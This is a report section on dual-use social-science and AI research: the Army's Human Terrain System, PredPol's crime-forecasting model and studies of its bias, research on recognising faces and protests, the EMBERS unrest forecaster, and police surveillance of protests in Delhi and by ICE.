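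The board also objected that team members could not always identify themselves as anthropologists, that they owed duties to the brigade as well as to the villagers, and that their presence might endanger anthropologists who had nothing to do with the Army. It doubted that anyone in a war zone could freely refuse an interview. A Defense Department photograph in *'Human terrain'* (González, 2008) illustrates the difficulty. In it, Major Robert Holbert, a team member, takes notes over tea with school administrators in an Afghan village that soldiers had sealed off and were searching.

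The board admitted that it was relying on public information and that its own commission on security work had not studied the programme systematically. It also described the war as a denial of human rights, which made it easier for the programme's supporters to dismiss the statement as political. Four days later the commission, whose members included both David Price and Kerry Fosher, took a milder line. In its *Final Report* (Peacock, Albro and colleagues, 2007), it declined to recommend that anthropologists avoid military and intelligence agencies altogether.

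The commission then spent a year on the programme itself and reported in December 2009. It found a "significant likelihood" that the military would use the teams' data as intelligence, and thought that researchers would be unable to control the data they had collected. It also found it odd that the programme had avoided review by an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve research on human subjects at US institutions. The commission could not establish what the programme was for. According to *Human Terrain Systems Report from the Am. Anth Association*, an extract from the Chronicle of Higher Education, the commission's report suggested that three Pentagon officials would give three different answers. The commission concluded that research under such conditions "can no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology" and advised the association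 to tell job seekers so.

### What the evaluations found

The Army's evidence came mostly from commanders. Davies's *The Truth About Human Terrain Teams* cites three studies, by West Point faculty in 2008, the Center for Naval Analyses in 2009–10 and the Institute for Defense Analyses in 2011–12. All three found that most commanders valued their teams. The Center for Naval Analyses, which Congress had asked for an independent assessment, interviewed 19 of the 71 commanders the teams had supported.

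These findings do not settle the dispute between McFate and her critics, because a commander might value a team for keeping him out of needless fights or for telling him whose house to raid. Schweitzer's figure is more relevant, but Price disputed it, and combat in one district can fall within a year for many reasons. In 2015, after the Human Terrain System had closed, the foreword to Sims's book still referred to the "absence of a strong empirical record" of the programme.

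Other evidence supports the commission's narrower forecast that the work would feed intelligence. From 2009 the Army's military intelligence budget funded the programme. In 2011 programme staff wrote an issue of the Army's intelligence bulletin, MIPB, and its *HTS Director's Message* described closer collaboration with the intelligence agencies. The director also wanted to support American commands around the world in "Phase 0", the period before a conflict begins, an aim close to Camelot's. According to NDU Press (2017), advocates such as Lieutenant General Michael Flynn later wanted to merge this kind of expertise with other intelligence assets, and a National Defense University study recommended moving it to special operations forces.

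None of this shows that an officer picked a target from a team's notes. Any proof would be in the brigades' targeting files. The table of cases therefore lists the Human Terrain System as a case where critics foresaw a repressive use, but the public record does not establish whether one followed.

The quality of the teams' work was a separate worry. In the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, Green describes serious deficiencies in the support they gave. An abrupt order then required all 150 team members to become government employees by the end of May 2009 or go home. Bad research might be useless to a brigade, as the Institutes' report from north-eastern Thailand had been. It might also be more dangerous than good research, since a mistaken link chart can send soldiers to the wrong family.

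### How far the code reached

The association warned of the danger early and publicly, and its code helped. The board cited specific clauses on harm and consent, and did not have to argue from scratch that the people being studied mattered more than the sponsor. But the danger was fairly easy to foresee, because the Army had announced who would use the research and in which wars, whereas Condominas had no sponsor to examine when he wrote about his Mnong Gar village.

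The warning also came from people outside the programme, while those inside had access to the same ethics code and made a different forecast. Michael Bhatia, a team member who died in a roadside bombing in Khost in May 2008, thought that some academics had invented an enemy without learning what the teams did. He and Matsuda seem to have been sincere. Researchers who must reflect on the consequences of their work can still conclude that those consequences will be good, particularly when the alternative is an army that does not understand the local population.

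The protest gave anthropologists who wanted a university career a reason not to join the programme, though it is hard to tell how many stayed away. More than 700 anthropologists signed a statement asking Congress to stop funding the programme, and in 2012 the association publicly denied a report that a recruiter would attend its annual meeting. The programme could still recruit political scientists, historians and sociologists, whom the code did not bind, and one of its better-known researchers was a musician and theologian. If the refusals kept out the people with the most field experience, they may have made the teams' work worse.

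In May 2010 the House Armed Services Committee restricted the Army's spending on the Human Terrain System until the committee received an assessment. The Army nevertheless made the programme permanent that year and kept it until September 2014, by which time the teams had left Afghanistan with the soldiers. Penn Today's *Embedded Conflicts* reports that the ethical objections were not the reason for closing it. CounterPunch's *Remaking the Human Terrain* (2015) puts the total cost at $726 million and reports that some officers had complained about the drain on other military work.

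In 2007, members of the American Anthropological Association passed a non-binding resolution against secrecy in research, and the reporter Josh Keller described a proposed revision of the association's ethics rules that would ban clandestine work. The code approved in November 2012 opens with the principle of doing no harm, and under it researchers should think through possible harms before starting their work (American Anthropological Association, 2012).

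### Minerva

The Pentagon also funded social science in a way that avoided most of these objections. In 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates started the Minerva Research Initiative, which paid universities for unclassified studies of subjects such as the Chinese military, terrorism, and religion and ideology. Researchers did not travel with soldiers, and they could publish what they found. Minerva therefore satisfied the old rule against secret reports, but it did not address Jones's complaint that published research was the problem. Redden (2020) reports that critics had a different worry, that Pentagon money was shaping which questions social scientists asked.

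The first Trump administration proposed to end Minerva's funding from the Pentagon's basic research office, about $11.4 million in 2020, and to stop 23 projects early. The programme survived until the second Trump administration. On 7 March 2025 the Pentagon (2025) announced that it was scrapping its whole social science portfolio, ending 91 studies and saving more than $30 million in the first year, which it wanted to spend on battlefield technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department "does not do climate change crap". Outside the Beltway's *Pentagon Shutters Research Programs* quotes Science magazine's report that the studies concerned threats such as climate change, extremism and disinformation.

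Nobody in these announcements mentioned harm to the people under study, which had been the anthropologists' concern since 1971. Evans (2025), who lost three Defense Department research projects, including an Army-funded study of AI policy, wrote the following month that the government had shut Minerva down entirely.

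## Predictive policing, from Army research to city patrols

In May 2006, nine months before the first Human Terrain team reached Afghanistan, the US Army Research Office awarded a grant to two professors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the mathematician Andrea Bertozzi and the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham. The Army wanted statistical methods for recognising hostile activity. Within six years, members of their group were selling American police departments software for planning patrols.

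### Burglars and insurgents

The Army's title for the grant mentioned counterterrorism. But Bertozzi's university website called the project "Spatio-temporal event pattern recognition", according to Truthout's *From Fallujah to the San Fernando Valley, Police Use Analytics to Target*, an investigation of the software's military origins. In a project report whose subject closely matches the Army's title, Galstyan, Bertozzi and colleagues (2011) proposed to track an unfolding terrorist plan much as engineers already tracked a moving vehicle. They listed video monitoring for homeland security among the immediate applications.

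Bertozzi and Brantingham were also studying burglary in Los Angeles, using police records and funding from the National Science Foundation, and they spoke openly about applying results from one subject to the other. Bertozzi said in a UCLA article that the burglary model could apply to gang violence or to improvised bombs in the Middle East. UC Irvine's *Fighting crime with math* reports that the Navy then paid the team to see whether the model could help explain insurgent groups in Iraq and Afghanistan.

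In a 2009 report, the UCLA researchers told the Army that they were developing new algorithms with the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), and that the work would provide tools "for dealing with insurgents and terrorists abroad". According to Truthout, which quotes the report, the researchers also compared insurgents directly with American gang members. In 1967 the American Institutes for Research had hoped to apply findings about Thai villagers to poor Americans. The UCLA team also worked in the other direction, testing methods in an American city that the Army might use overseas.

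A second Army grant ran from 2010 to 2014. Bertozzi, Brantingham and Mohler (2014) wrote in its final report, *Dynamic Models of Insurgent Activity*, that police in more than 30 cities were already using models from their earlier papers. The grant paid for extending these ideas to insurgents, email traffic and the spread of emotion through crowds. The team fitted the same family of models to gang violence in Los Angeles, terrorist attacks in Northern Ireland and Israel, and civilian deaths in Iraq. One paper used the timing of emails to infer who led a group. The report lists journal articles but names no military unit that used the results.

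The police work moved faster. In 2010 the LAPD received $3 million from the US Justice Department's research arm for projects that included crime prediction, and agreed to test Brantingham's algorithms on property crime. In 2012 Brantingham and George Mohler, a former UCLA postdoctoral researcher, incorporated a company called PredPol with Santa Cruz businessmen. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, put the National Science Foundation's support for the underlying research at more than $1.7 million. Investors added $3.7 million between 2012 and 2014.

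### The aftershock model

PredPol's method came from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake makes another nearby more likely for a while, and criminologists had found something similar in burglary, since thieves often return to a street where they have succeeded. Brantingham, who had earlier studied how ancient people settled the Tibetan plateau, compared criminals to foragers and said that choosing a car to steal was like choosing an animal to hunt.

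The software divides a city into squares about 150 metres wide and gives each a daily crime rate made of two parts. The first part is a background rate, estimated from the past year's records. The second is a boost after each recorded crime, which fades with time. As Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, write it, the rate in one square at time t is

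λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate, tᵢ is the time of each earlier crime in the square, and the sum runs over all of those crimes. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is the rate at which the effect fades.

If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, five crimes set off one more on average, and the boost from each crime halves about every seven days. Each crime initially adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the daily rate. In a square with a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, or three to four a year, a burglary two days ago now adds 0.02 × e^(−0.2), or about 0.016, and one ten days ago adds 0.02 × e^(−1), or about 0.007. The total rate is about 0.034 crimes a day, more than three times the background rate.

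A second square has a higher background rate, 0.03, but no recent crime, so today it ranks below the first. If nothing happens in either square for a week, the first square's rate drops to about 0.022 and the second ranks higher. Each morning the computer ranked all the squares in this way, and officers received a map of the top twenty for their area and shift.

The model uses no names, ages, races or incomes. It has no data on unrecorded crimes, and it treats a burglary that a victim reported the same as an offence that a passing officer noticed.

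### The field trials

In a paper published in 2015, Mohler and colleagues tested the method against professional crime analysts. In three divisions of the LAPD, over 510 days between November 2011 and January 2013, the algorithm and an analyst each produced a daily map with the same number of boxes, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know that there were two kinds. They were told to use spare time to "get in the box" and to police whatever they saw there. In Kent, in south-east England, the researchers compared the algorithm's predictions with the analysts' over 58 days in 2013 but gave neither to patrols.

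The algorithm predicted crime better than the analyst in every area. In the two Kent divisions, its boxes caught 9.8 and 6.8 per cent of crimes, compared with 6.8 and 4.0 per cent for the analyst's. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, on days when officers did not have the map being scored, the algorithm caught 4.7 per cent and the analyst 2.1 per cent. The algorithm's share there was 46 crimes in roughly 4,700 boxes, or about one crime per hundred boxes.

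The evidence that the maps reduced crime is weaker. The researchers compared each day's crime with the minutes officers spent in the boxes. They estimated that average patrols using the algorithm's maps prevented 4.3 crimes a week in each division, a fall of 7.4 per cent. The estimated effect with the analysts' maps was about half as large and could have been due to chance. However, the trial randomly assigned which map officers carried, not how long they stayed in the boxes. Officers went to the boxes between emergency calls, so they had more time to go on days with little crime. This may explain some of the link between patrol time and low crime.

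The paper disclosed that two of its authors had founded PredPol and that three others sat on the company's board of advisors. In 2018 the founders conceded that their data were not precise enough to show that the algorithm had cut crime more than the analysts had. A separate trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012, funded by the National Institute of Justice, compared another forecasting model with ordinary hot-spot policing. The evaluators found no significant difference in property crime.

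### How patrols feed the forecast

A forecast built on police records can go wrong when patrols create the records. In a hypothetical city, two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in the north and 40 in the south, only because they used to patrol the north more. They now send out 100 patrols a month, and one patrol in ten finds a crime in either district.

If the police divide the patrols in proportion to the records, 60 go north and find six crimes, and 40 go south and find four. The north then has 66 recorded crimes and the south has 44, so the north's share is still 60 per cent. The police can continue this way for years without learning that the districts are alike. If they instead send every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the north has 70 after one month and 80 after two, while the south stays at 40. PredPol's list of the top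 twenty squares is closer to this second rule.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled police who choose a district at random in proportion to past records and learn only about the crimes they find there. They proved that the system ends up sending all patrols to the district where they find crime more often, even if they find it 11 per cent of the time there and 10 per cent in the other. With a difference this small, that would take a very long time. If both districts start with 100 recorded crimes, the 11 per cent district needs more than 200,000 before the other has half as many. Larger differences, or a rule that always picks the district with the most recorded crime, produce the same result much sooner.

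Residents also report crimes, including in places without patrols, and this weakens the loop. In Ensign and colleagues' formula, if residents report accurately and their reports count as much as patrols' discoveries, the district with the 10 per cent rate gets about 46 per cent of patrols, compared with a fair share of 48 per cent. If the second district has twice the crime, the first gets 27 per cent instead of 33. The distortion remains, but it is modest and the system no longer runs away. Ensign and colleagues also showed how to correct the input by giving less weight to crimes that officers find where the system was already likely to send them.

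The best-known test with real records came a year earlier. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crimes and compared the result with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city, but the police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two poor, largely non-white areas as elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to these areas. Black residents would have been targeted by police at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

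Lum and Isaac then simulated this feedback loop. They assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime than before in targeted squares, and they fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm each day. The gap between the forecast crime rate in those squares and the rate elsewhere kept widening.

### The founders' defence

PredPol had a good answer to the Oakland study, that it did not predict drug crimes. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, explained in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that officers can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. The Los Angeles trial had covered only burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually discover and report themselves.

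In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on the algorithm's days and the analysts' days of the Los Angeles trial. They found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. The number of arrests in the three divisions as a whole was also about the same.

Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled, from 169 on the analysts' days to 326 on the algorithm's days, after adjusting for the uneven number of days. The founders pointed out that the algorithm's boxes also contained about twice as much crime, so arrests per crime did not rise. That is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but the number of arrests also matters to people who live in the boxes. In the Southwest division's boxes, police arrested 158 Black people on the algorithm's days and 71 on the analysts' days.

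The trial could not settle the argument about feedback, because the two kinds of map alternated at random and the longest of the three tests lasted eight months, so any loop had little chance to build up. Brantingham and colleagues also said their study could not show whether the arrests on both kinds of day were biased to begin with. They thought "pessimism may be warranted" if police used the method for discretionary crimes or with personal information.

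The founders' case includes arguments beyond arrests. A crime map drawn by hand also reflects its maker's prejudices, which nobody can inspect. The analyst in Kent whom the algorithm outperformed spent three to four hours a day studying where known offenders and their associates lived and worked. A method that uses only the type, place and time of each crime intrudes less on people's private lives. Poor neighbourhoods suffer more crime of many kinds, and their residents may want more police there. Brantingham and colleagues asked whether police who ignored an accurate forecast for fear of bias would be negligent.

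### What PredPol told the police

Outsiders first saw PredPol's forecasts in bulk in 2021, because the company had left them on an open server. The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million predictions made for 38 American police agencies between 2018 and 2021. They sorted each area's neighbourhoods by number of predictions and compared the neighbourhoods' residents with the local average.

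In 32 of the 38 places, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole, and in 27 they had a higher share of households earning less than $45,000. In 28 places, White residents were over-represented in the neighbourhoods with the fewest predictions. One neighbourhood of 1,810 people in Jacksonville, Texas, drew more than 12,000 predictions in under two years, though the company said the police department had caused some of these by setting up too many shifts.

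MacDonald told the reporters that such areas received more patrols because their residents reported more crime. His explanation is partly true and hard to check. According to federal surveys, victims reported only 40 per cent of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020. White victims were less likely to report violence than Black or Latino victims, so a forecast that relies on victims' calls will somewhat understate crime in white neighbourhoods, even if no officer is biased.

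The predictions may have had little effect on patrols. In the departments that supplied arrest records, arrests in an area were no more common on days when the software predicted crime there than on other days. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to fewer than 2 per cent of predictions. The Markup could not link any arrest to the software, and almost every department refused to release data on where its officers had gone. The study provides strong evidence of what the software recommended but much weaker evidence of how police used it.

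It also found that four departments were predicting drug crimes, a use the company had warned against. One was in Piscataway, New Jersey, where the police chief did not recall any advice on the subject. MacDonald said the company gave such guidance when it set up each customer but left the choice to the police. PredPol had thus foreseen a discriminatory use of its product but done little to stop it.

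The files also contained forecasts of protests in Bahrain, a monarchy whose government had crushed an uprising in 2011. Thompson reports in *Can Bahrain predict a protest?* that the company had mapped past protests there, apparently to demonstrate its product. It is not known who the client was or whether a sale followed. The formula would not have needed to change, because protests, like burglaries, have a place and a time.

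### Who foresaw the problem

The researchers and their company considered civil liberties early on. They responded to the fear that the software would single out individuals, but their response did not address how police might treat everyone in a neighbourhood. Reporters kept asking about *Minority Report*, a film in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. In a press report republished by Predictive Analytics World, Brantingham answered that the software predicted where and when crime was likely, "not who will commit it". An early article about the research, *Predictive Policing*, quoted him saying much the same and concluded that questions of free will and civil liberty were "not really relevant". PredPol's founders claimed that leaving out personal information removed any concern about profiling.

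Mohler and colleagues' 2015 paper mentions a feedback loop but does not discuss racial bias or misuse. They noted that patrols deter crime, so a heavily patrolled square may look safer than it is, and they suggested adding patrol times to the model. They did not mention the opposite effect, in which patrols record crimes that would otherwise go unnoticed, although the same patrols cause it in the same square and no new data was needed to see it.

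Others had already raised the danger. In 2012, the year PredPol was founded, the law professor Andrew Ferguson examined how a prediction might affect an officer's suspicions about people in the area. About two years later Hamid Khan, an organiser with the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in Los Angeles, told Truthout that predictive policing was "a feedback loop of injustice". He argued that records of past crime would send officers back to poor, mostly non-white neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac tested this claim in 2016.

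A competitor under the same commercial pressures also saw the problem. Robert Cheetham, who created HunchLab, told The Markup that his company had worried about police using its maps as an excuse for "being around too much". HunchLab responded by evening out the number of predictions for each neighbourhood.

By 2018 a team led by one of PredPol's founders had calculated that the company's algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. The team designed a version that spread patrols more evenly but was somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it, because MacDonald thought it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The company also did not send the study to its customers, and MacDonald said this was because the researchers had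 done it independently of PredPol. Brantingham separately analysed how bias enters crime data and called his results a first step towards algorithms that could handle it.

Ignorance may explain what the early papers left out, but it cannot explain what the company did after 2018. By then it knew the size of the disparity and had an imperfect remedy, which it decided not to use. Whether the patrols amounted to repressive use depends on how officers treated residents, and police departments have mostly not released records of this.

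### "I'm just an engineer"

In February 2018 Brantingham and six co-authors, most of them computer scientists, presented a different kind of police tool at a conference on AI, ethics and society in New Orleans. It was a neural network that classified crimes as gang-related or not, using only four facts: the main weapon, the number of suspects, the neighbourhood and the type of place, such as an alley. The team had trained it on LAPD records from 2014 to 2016.

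Audience members asked how the team knew that the police records were unbiased, and what would happen to someone the system wrongly linked to a gang. Hau Chan, the computer scientist giving the talk, said he could not be sure how people would use the tool. "I'm just an engineer," he added, according to Science magazine. A Google engineer in the audience quoted a satirical song about the rocket designer Wernher von Braun and walked out.

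The question about mistaken labels could be answered without predicting exactly what the LAPD would do with a research prototype, which nobody could have done. In California a gang label could lengthen a prison sentence, and in 2016 the state auditor had found 42 people in the state's gang database who, according to their records, were less than a year old when police entered them. Chan's team included people who could have answered, such as Brantingham, who knew the arguments about biased police data well, and Jorja Leap, an expert on gangs. The division of labour seems to have let Chan, who was presenting, treat the question as someone else's.

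### PredPol's end and the law

Kent Police dropped PredPol in 2018 because the force could not show that the software's forecasts reduced crime. The LAPD stopped using it in April 2020, citing cost, though the department's inspector general had been unable to tell whether the software worked and residents had protested against it. That summer more than 1,400 mathematicians urged their colleagues to stop working with the police. PredPol, the company, changed its name to Geolitica in 2021 and shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and already owned HunchLab, hired Geolitica's engineers.

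Shortly before the company ceased operations, the reporters who had found the open server checked 23,631 of its 2018 predictions for Plainfield against crime reports. Fewer than 100, or less than one in 200, had come true. The company could not credit patrols with preventing the rest, because Plainfield's officers had rarely gone to the predicted locations.

Other firms continue to sell forecasts, often as one feature of a larger police data system. In the United States the rules are mostly local. Santa Cruz, PredPol's home town, banned predictive policing in 2020, and a few other cities followed. In January 2024 seven members of Congress asked the Justice Department to stop paying for such systems until the department could show that they did not discriminate, but by the end of 2025 Congress had passed no law on them. Courts have been more useful to people whom police single out by name.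 The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, had sent deputies to the homes of people on a list of likely future offenders, some of them children. The office admitted in December 2024, to settle a lawsuit, that it had violated their constitutional rights.

Amnesty International counted 32 UK police forces that had used systems to predict where crime would occur and 11 that had used systems to predict individuals' behaviour. In February 2025 it called for a ban on both kinds of system. But in August 2025 the government announced funding for an AI map of England and Wales, due by 2030, that would forecast where crime was likely to occur.

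Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has barred police from using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling or personality traits. In June 2023 the European Parliament had voted for a wider ban that also covered predictions about places, but the final text left those out. The European Commission's guidelines confirm that forecasts about places generally remain legal, unless police use them to profile individuals. A system like PredPol would therefore escape the ban because, as its founders had always said, it predicts where and when crimes will happen, not who will commit them.

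## Recognising and forecasting protest

PredPol needed only the dates and places of protests in Bahrain to map them. Other researchers have worked directly on protest or on closely related tasks, such as recognising masked faces and spotting violence in a crowd. Four such projects, published between 2014 and 2018, are old enough to compare with what police now do at demonstrations.

### Faces behind scarves

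For the disguised-face paper of 2017, Singh and colleagues trained a neural network to find 14 points on a face: ten around the eyes and eyebrows, one on the nose and three on the lips. The program joins the points in a star centred on the nose and measures the angles. To identify someone in disguise, it compares these angles with those in ordinary photographs and computes a score for each photograph:

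τ = Σ |θᵢ − φᵢ|

Here θᵢ is the angle of point i in the disguised picture and φᵢ is the same angle in the ordinary one. The program picks the photograph with the smallest τ.

Existing collections held too few disguised faces to train such a network, so the team made two sets of 2,000 pictures, one with plain backgrounds and one with cluttered ones. Twenty-five people aged 18 to 30 posed in ten disguises. In each test the program had to find the disguised person among five photographs, so a random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time. Against cluttered backgrounds, the program was right 83 per cent of the time for people in a cap and 67 per cent for people in a scarf. Accuracy was 56 per cent for people wearing both, and 43 per cent for people who also wore glasses.

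Police would have to search far more than five photographs. Suppose the method ranks the right photograph above any single wrong one nine times in ten, independently of the others. It would then rank the right photograph first among five 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴), close to the result for scarves, but first among fifty less than 1 per cent of the time. The real decline would be gentler because some pictures are easier than others. Even so, the method was far from able to find a masked stranger in a police database.

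Singh and colleagues named no sponsor in the paper and did not discuss who might use the method. But Singh told Manning in an interview that the idea came from the failures of face recognition after crimes like the Boston bombings, that the work was "very interesting for law enforcement", and that its possible applications were "beyond imagination". He told VICE that the team wanted the software to run without a wireless connection so that police could use it on the spot. He also hoped it would one day recognise people in rigid masks, such as the Guy Fawkes masks of the hacking collective Anonymous.

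Singh had therefore foreseen who would use the software and how, but he imagined the targets as criminals. Critics soon pointed out that they could also be protesters. Zeynep Tufekci, who thought the paper itself minor, added that even if such software made mistakes, the police could find it accurate enough to justify using it widely. Quartz noted that the team had released both sets of pictures for others to improve on, and these may have been more useful than the results.

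### Violence seen from a drone

Nine months later, three of the four authors published a second paper, *Eye in the Sky* (Singh, Patil and Omkar, 2018), which described a drone that could pick out violent people "in public areas or large gatherings". The program finds each person in the image, locates 14 points on the body from head to ankles, and measures the angles between the limbs. It then labels the person as neutral or as punching, kicking, stabbing, shooting or strangling.

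Twenty-five volunteers aged 18 to 25 acted out the attacks while a small drone filmed them from heights of two to eight metres. The program was right 94.1 per cent of the time when the image contained one violent person and 84 per cent when it contained five. DroneLife (2018) reports 79.8 per cent for ten people, which Singh attributed to the system failing to detect some of them. According to Security Today's *Drones Using AI to Spot Violent Behavior in Crowds* (2018), the volunteers in the footage stood well apart and attacked each other with exaggerated movements.

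A real crowd would also be harder because almost nobody at a demonstration is attacking anyone, whereas nearly half of the people in the training images were. If ten people in a march of 10,000 turned violent and the program wrongly flagged only one peaceful marcher in a hundred, it would flag about 100 peaceful people and at most ten attackers. Police who acted on its alerts would mostly stop the wrong people.

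Singh said that the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing had inspired the work, although none of the five poses would have identified a man carrying a bomb in a rucksack. Murison (2018), again an outsider, warned that the system "could just be another tool of tyranny" in the hands of an authoritarian government or an unchecked police force.

The drone paper was Singh's next on a closely related subject, and he and his colleagues wrote nothing in it about misuse. In 2017 Singh could say that he had been thinking only of criminals, but by 2018 he had publicly accepted that Tufekci's concern was valid. He may have thought safeguards were a job for lawmakers, since he had told VICE that the technology "has to be regulated somehow".

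### Forecasting unrest

In 1964 the planners of Project Camelot promised the US Army an early-warning system for unrest abroad, but they never built it. About fifty years later the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, paid for one that worked, called EMBERS. It covered ten Latin American countries, including three of the five on Camelot's list. According to *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014), it had been issuing live forecasts since November 2012, and MITRE, an independent research organisation, scored them.

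Each EMBERS forecast gave the date of a protest, the city, the section of the population involved and the reason. MITRE's analysts compared the forecasts with a monthly catalogue of protests reported in newspapers, and awarded up to one point for each of the four parts. EMBERS combined several models. One looked for announcements of protests in the news and on social media, and worked out which dates and places phrases like "next Saturday" and "the square" referred to. Others used food prices, exchange rates, the spread of appeals on Twitter, and statistics on Tor, a network that hides its users' identities.

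*EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reported the system's scores after three years. Of the system's alerts, 87 per cent matched a real event, and the alerts covered 79 per cent of the events in the catalogue. On average they came 9.8 days before the newspaper report. The average quality score was 3.4 out of 4, just short of IARPA's target of 3.5.

The system's mistakes show how much it depended on what organisers published. It missed the start of the huge Brazilian protests of June 2013 but forecast their growth, and about 68 per cent of its alerts in that period came from the model that reads announcements. It underestimated the Brazilian protests of March 2015 because its rules for reading dates, translated from Spanish, worked badly in Portuguese. In Mexico it missed the size of a protest on 1 December 2014, perhaps because it could not read a hashtag that abbreviated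 the date. The groups that announce their plans most openly are therefore the easiest to forecast.

EMBERS also generated short summaries of its alerts. One forecast a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February 2014 and listed the opposition leader Leopoldo López among the main figures. López surrendered to the Venezuelan authorities at a rally in the city that day. EMBERS produced its alerts for US government analysts, and nothing suggests that the system played any part in his arrest. But an interior ministry with a similar system could use such a summary to decide whom to detain before a march.

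Unlike Singh's team, Muthiah and colleagues included a section on ethics in their paper. They wrote that both democratic and non-democratic governments could abuse civil-unrest forecasts, and that the right safeguard was accountable democracy, "not outlawing science". They also argued that forecasts could do good, because a government that learns of a grievance in time can respond to it, and fewer people may then need to march. They wrote that dictators often fall because they do not know what citizens really think, so better information might persuade some of them to negotiate a peaceful transition. They pointed out that Brazil, Chile and Mexico had moved to democracy without a civil war.

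This argument depends on what the ruler does with the information. A ruler who learns that a march will probably fill a certain square on Tuesday can make a concession, but can also use the forecast to decide where police should put barricades. The forecasters have no say in the choice. The section discusses the team's own system, which is more than most researchers attempt, but it says only that governments may abuse the forecasts. It doesn't specify who would be targeted or what would be done to them, so nobody could later check whether the warning had come true.

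### Pictures of protest

Political scientists who study protest have long lacked good data, and governments often publish inaccurate figures on violence or none at all. Won, Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo (2017), in *Protest Activity Detection and Perceived Violence Estimation from Social Media Images*, proposed using the pictures that people post online. They collected 40,764 images, of which 11,659 showed protests, and trained a neural network to recognise the protest images. When shown a random protest image and a random image of something else, the network scored the protest image higher about 97 per cent of the time.

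The team also measured how violent a protest looked. They asked ten paid online workers per pair to choose the more violent-looking image in 58,295 pairs of protest images, and turned the answers into a score for each image. The network's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with these scores. The researchers then used the network to compare images from the Women's March, Black Lives Matter, and protests in South Korea, Hong Kong and Venezuela. They also compared who had taken part in the first two, using separate software that estimated people's gender and race from their faces.

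Violence scores were higher for images with faces the software classed as Black (a correlation of 0.19) and lower for those with faces it classed as white (−0.17). Won and colleagues suggested that some groups might have taken part in more violent protests, or that the events themselves had differed. They did not discuss the possibility that the workers saw Black protesters as more violent than white protesters doing the same things. A police force that used the scores to decide which marches needed riot officers would repeat any such prejudice.

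Won and colleagues released their images and labels but wrote nothing about misuse. Their system did not identify individuals, which may be why the danger did not occur to them. But they also used a collection of roughly 6.4 billion tweets with exact locations to map protest images across the United States. A government could use the same method to find demonstrations as they form, and general-purpose AI models can now do much of the labelling.

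### What police now do at protests

In June 2026 students began weeks of protest at Jantar Mantar, a traditional site for demonstrations in Delhi, after someone leaked a national medical entrance exam and the authorities cancelled the results. A satirical youth movement, the Cockroach Janta Party, led the protests. The reporters Inzamam and Kar saw drones, a permanent surveillance tower and a police van with eight cameras that compared faces with police databases in real time (*In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*, 2026).

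The police do not dispute using face recognition at the CJP protests. On 18 August they told India's Supreme Court that they had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site in one week in July, according to Roy in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They said the system did not create profiles of peaceful protesters, but it can find people on a list only by checking every face in view. The police also said the list covered people accused of serious offences, so a "criminal record" here does not necessarily mean a conviction.

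The opposition politician A. A. Rahim asked the Supreme Court in July to declare the surveillance in Delhi unconstitutional. In *Writ Petition under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Rahim, 2026), he alleges that officers took protesters' fingerprints at random to intimidate them and threatened to send photographs of some to their parents and colleges. According to the petition, the police said in 2022 that they generally used face recognition only for missing persons, serious crimes and unidentified bodies, and that they counted a similarity score of 80 per cent as a match. If this is accurate, the police had extended the system to a lawful protest within four years.

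The court asked the government and the police to respond in August (Hindustan Times, *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition*, 2026). In October, the police were planning AI-equipped riot vans and a network of face-recognition cameras, according to McConvey's *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* (2026).

Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (July 2025) reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using border technology on protesters and activists as well as migrants. In early 2026, Biometric Update described an ICE agent who greeted a protester by name, although they had never met, and then told her that he had face recognition. Another agent photographed a woman and told her that she was now in a "domestic terrorism" database. Activists counted at least seven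 US citizens around Minneapolis whom agents had told they were being recorded with face recognition.

Videos of some of these encounters show what agents told people, but not whether the database exists. Whether it exists may not matter much under this report's definition, because an agent who falsely tells a peaceful protester that she is on a terrorism list is still using the technology to intimidate her.

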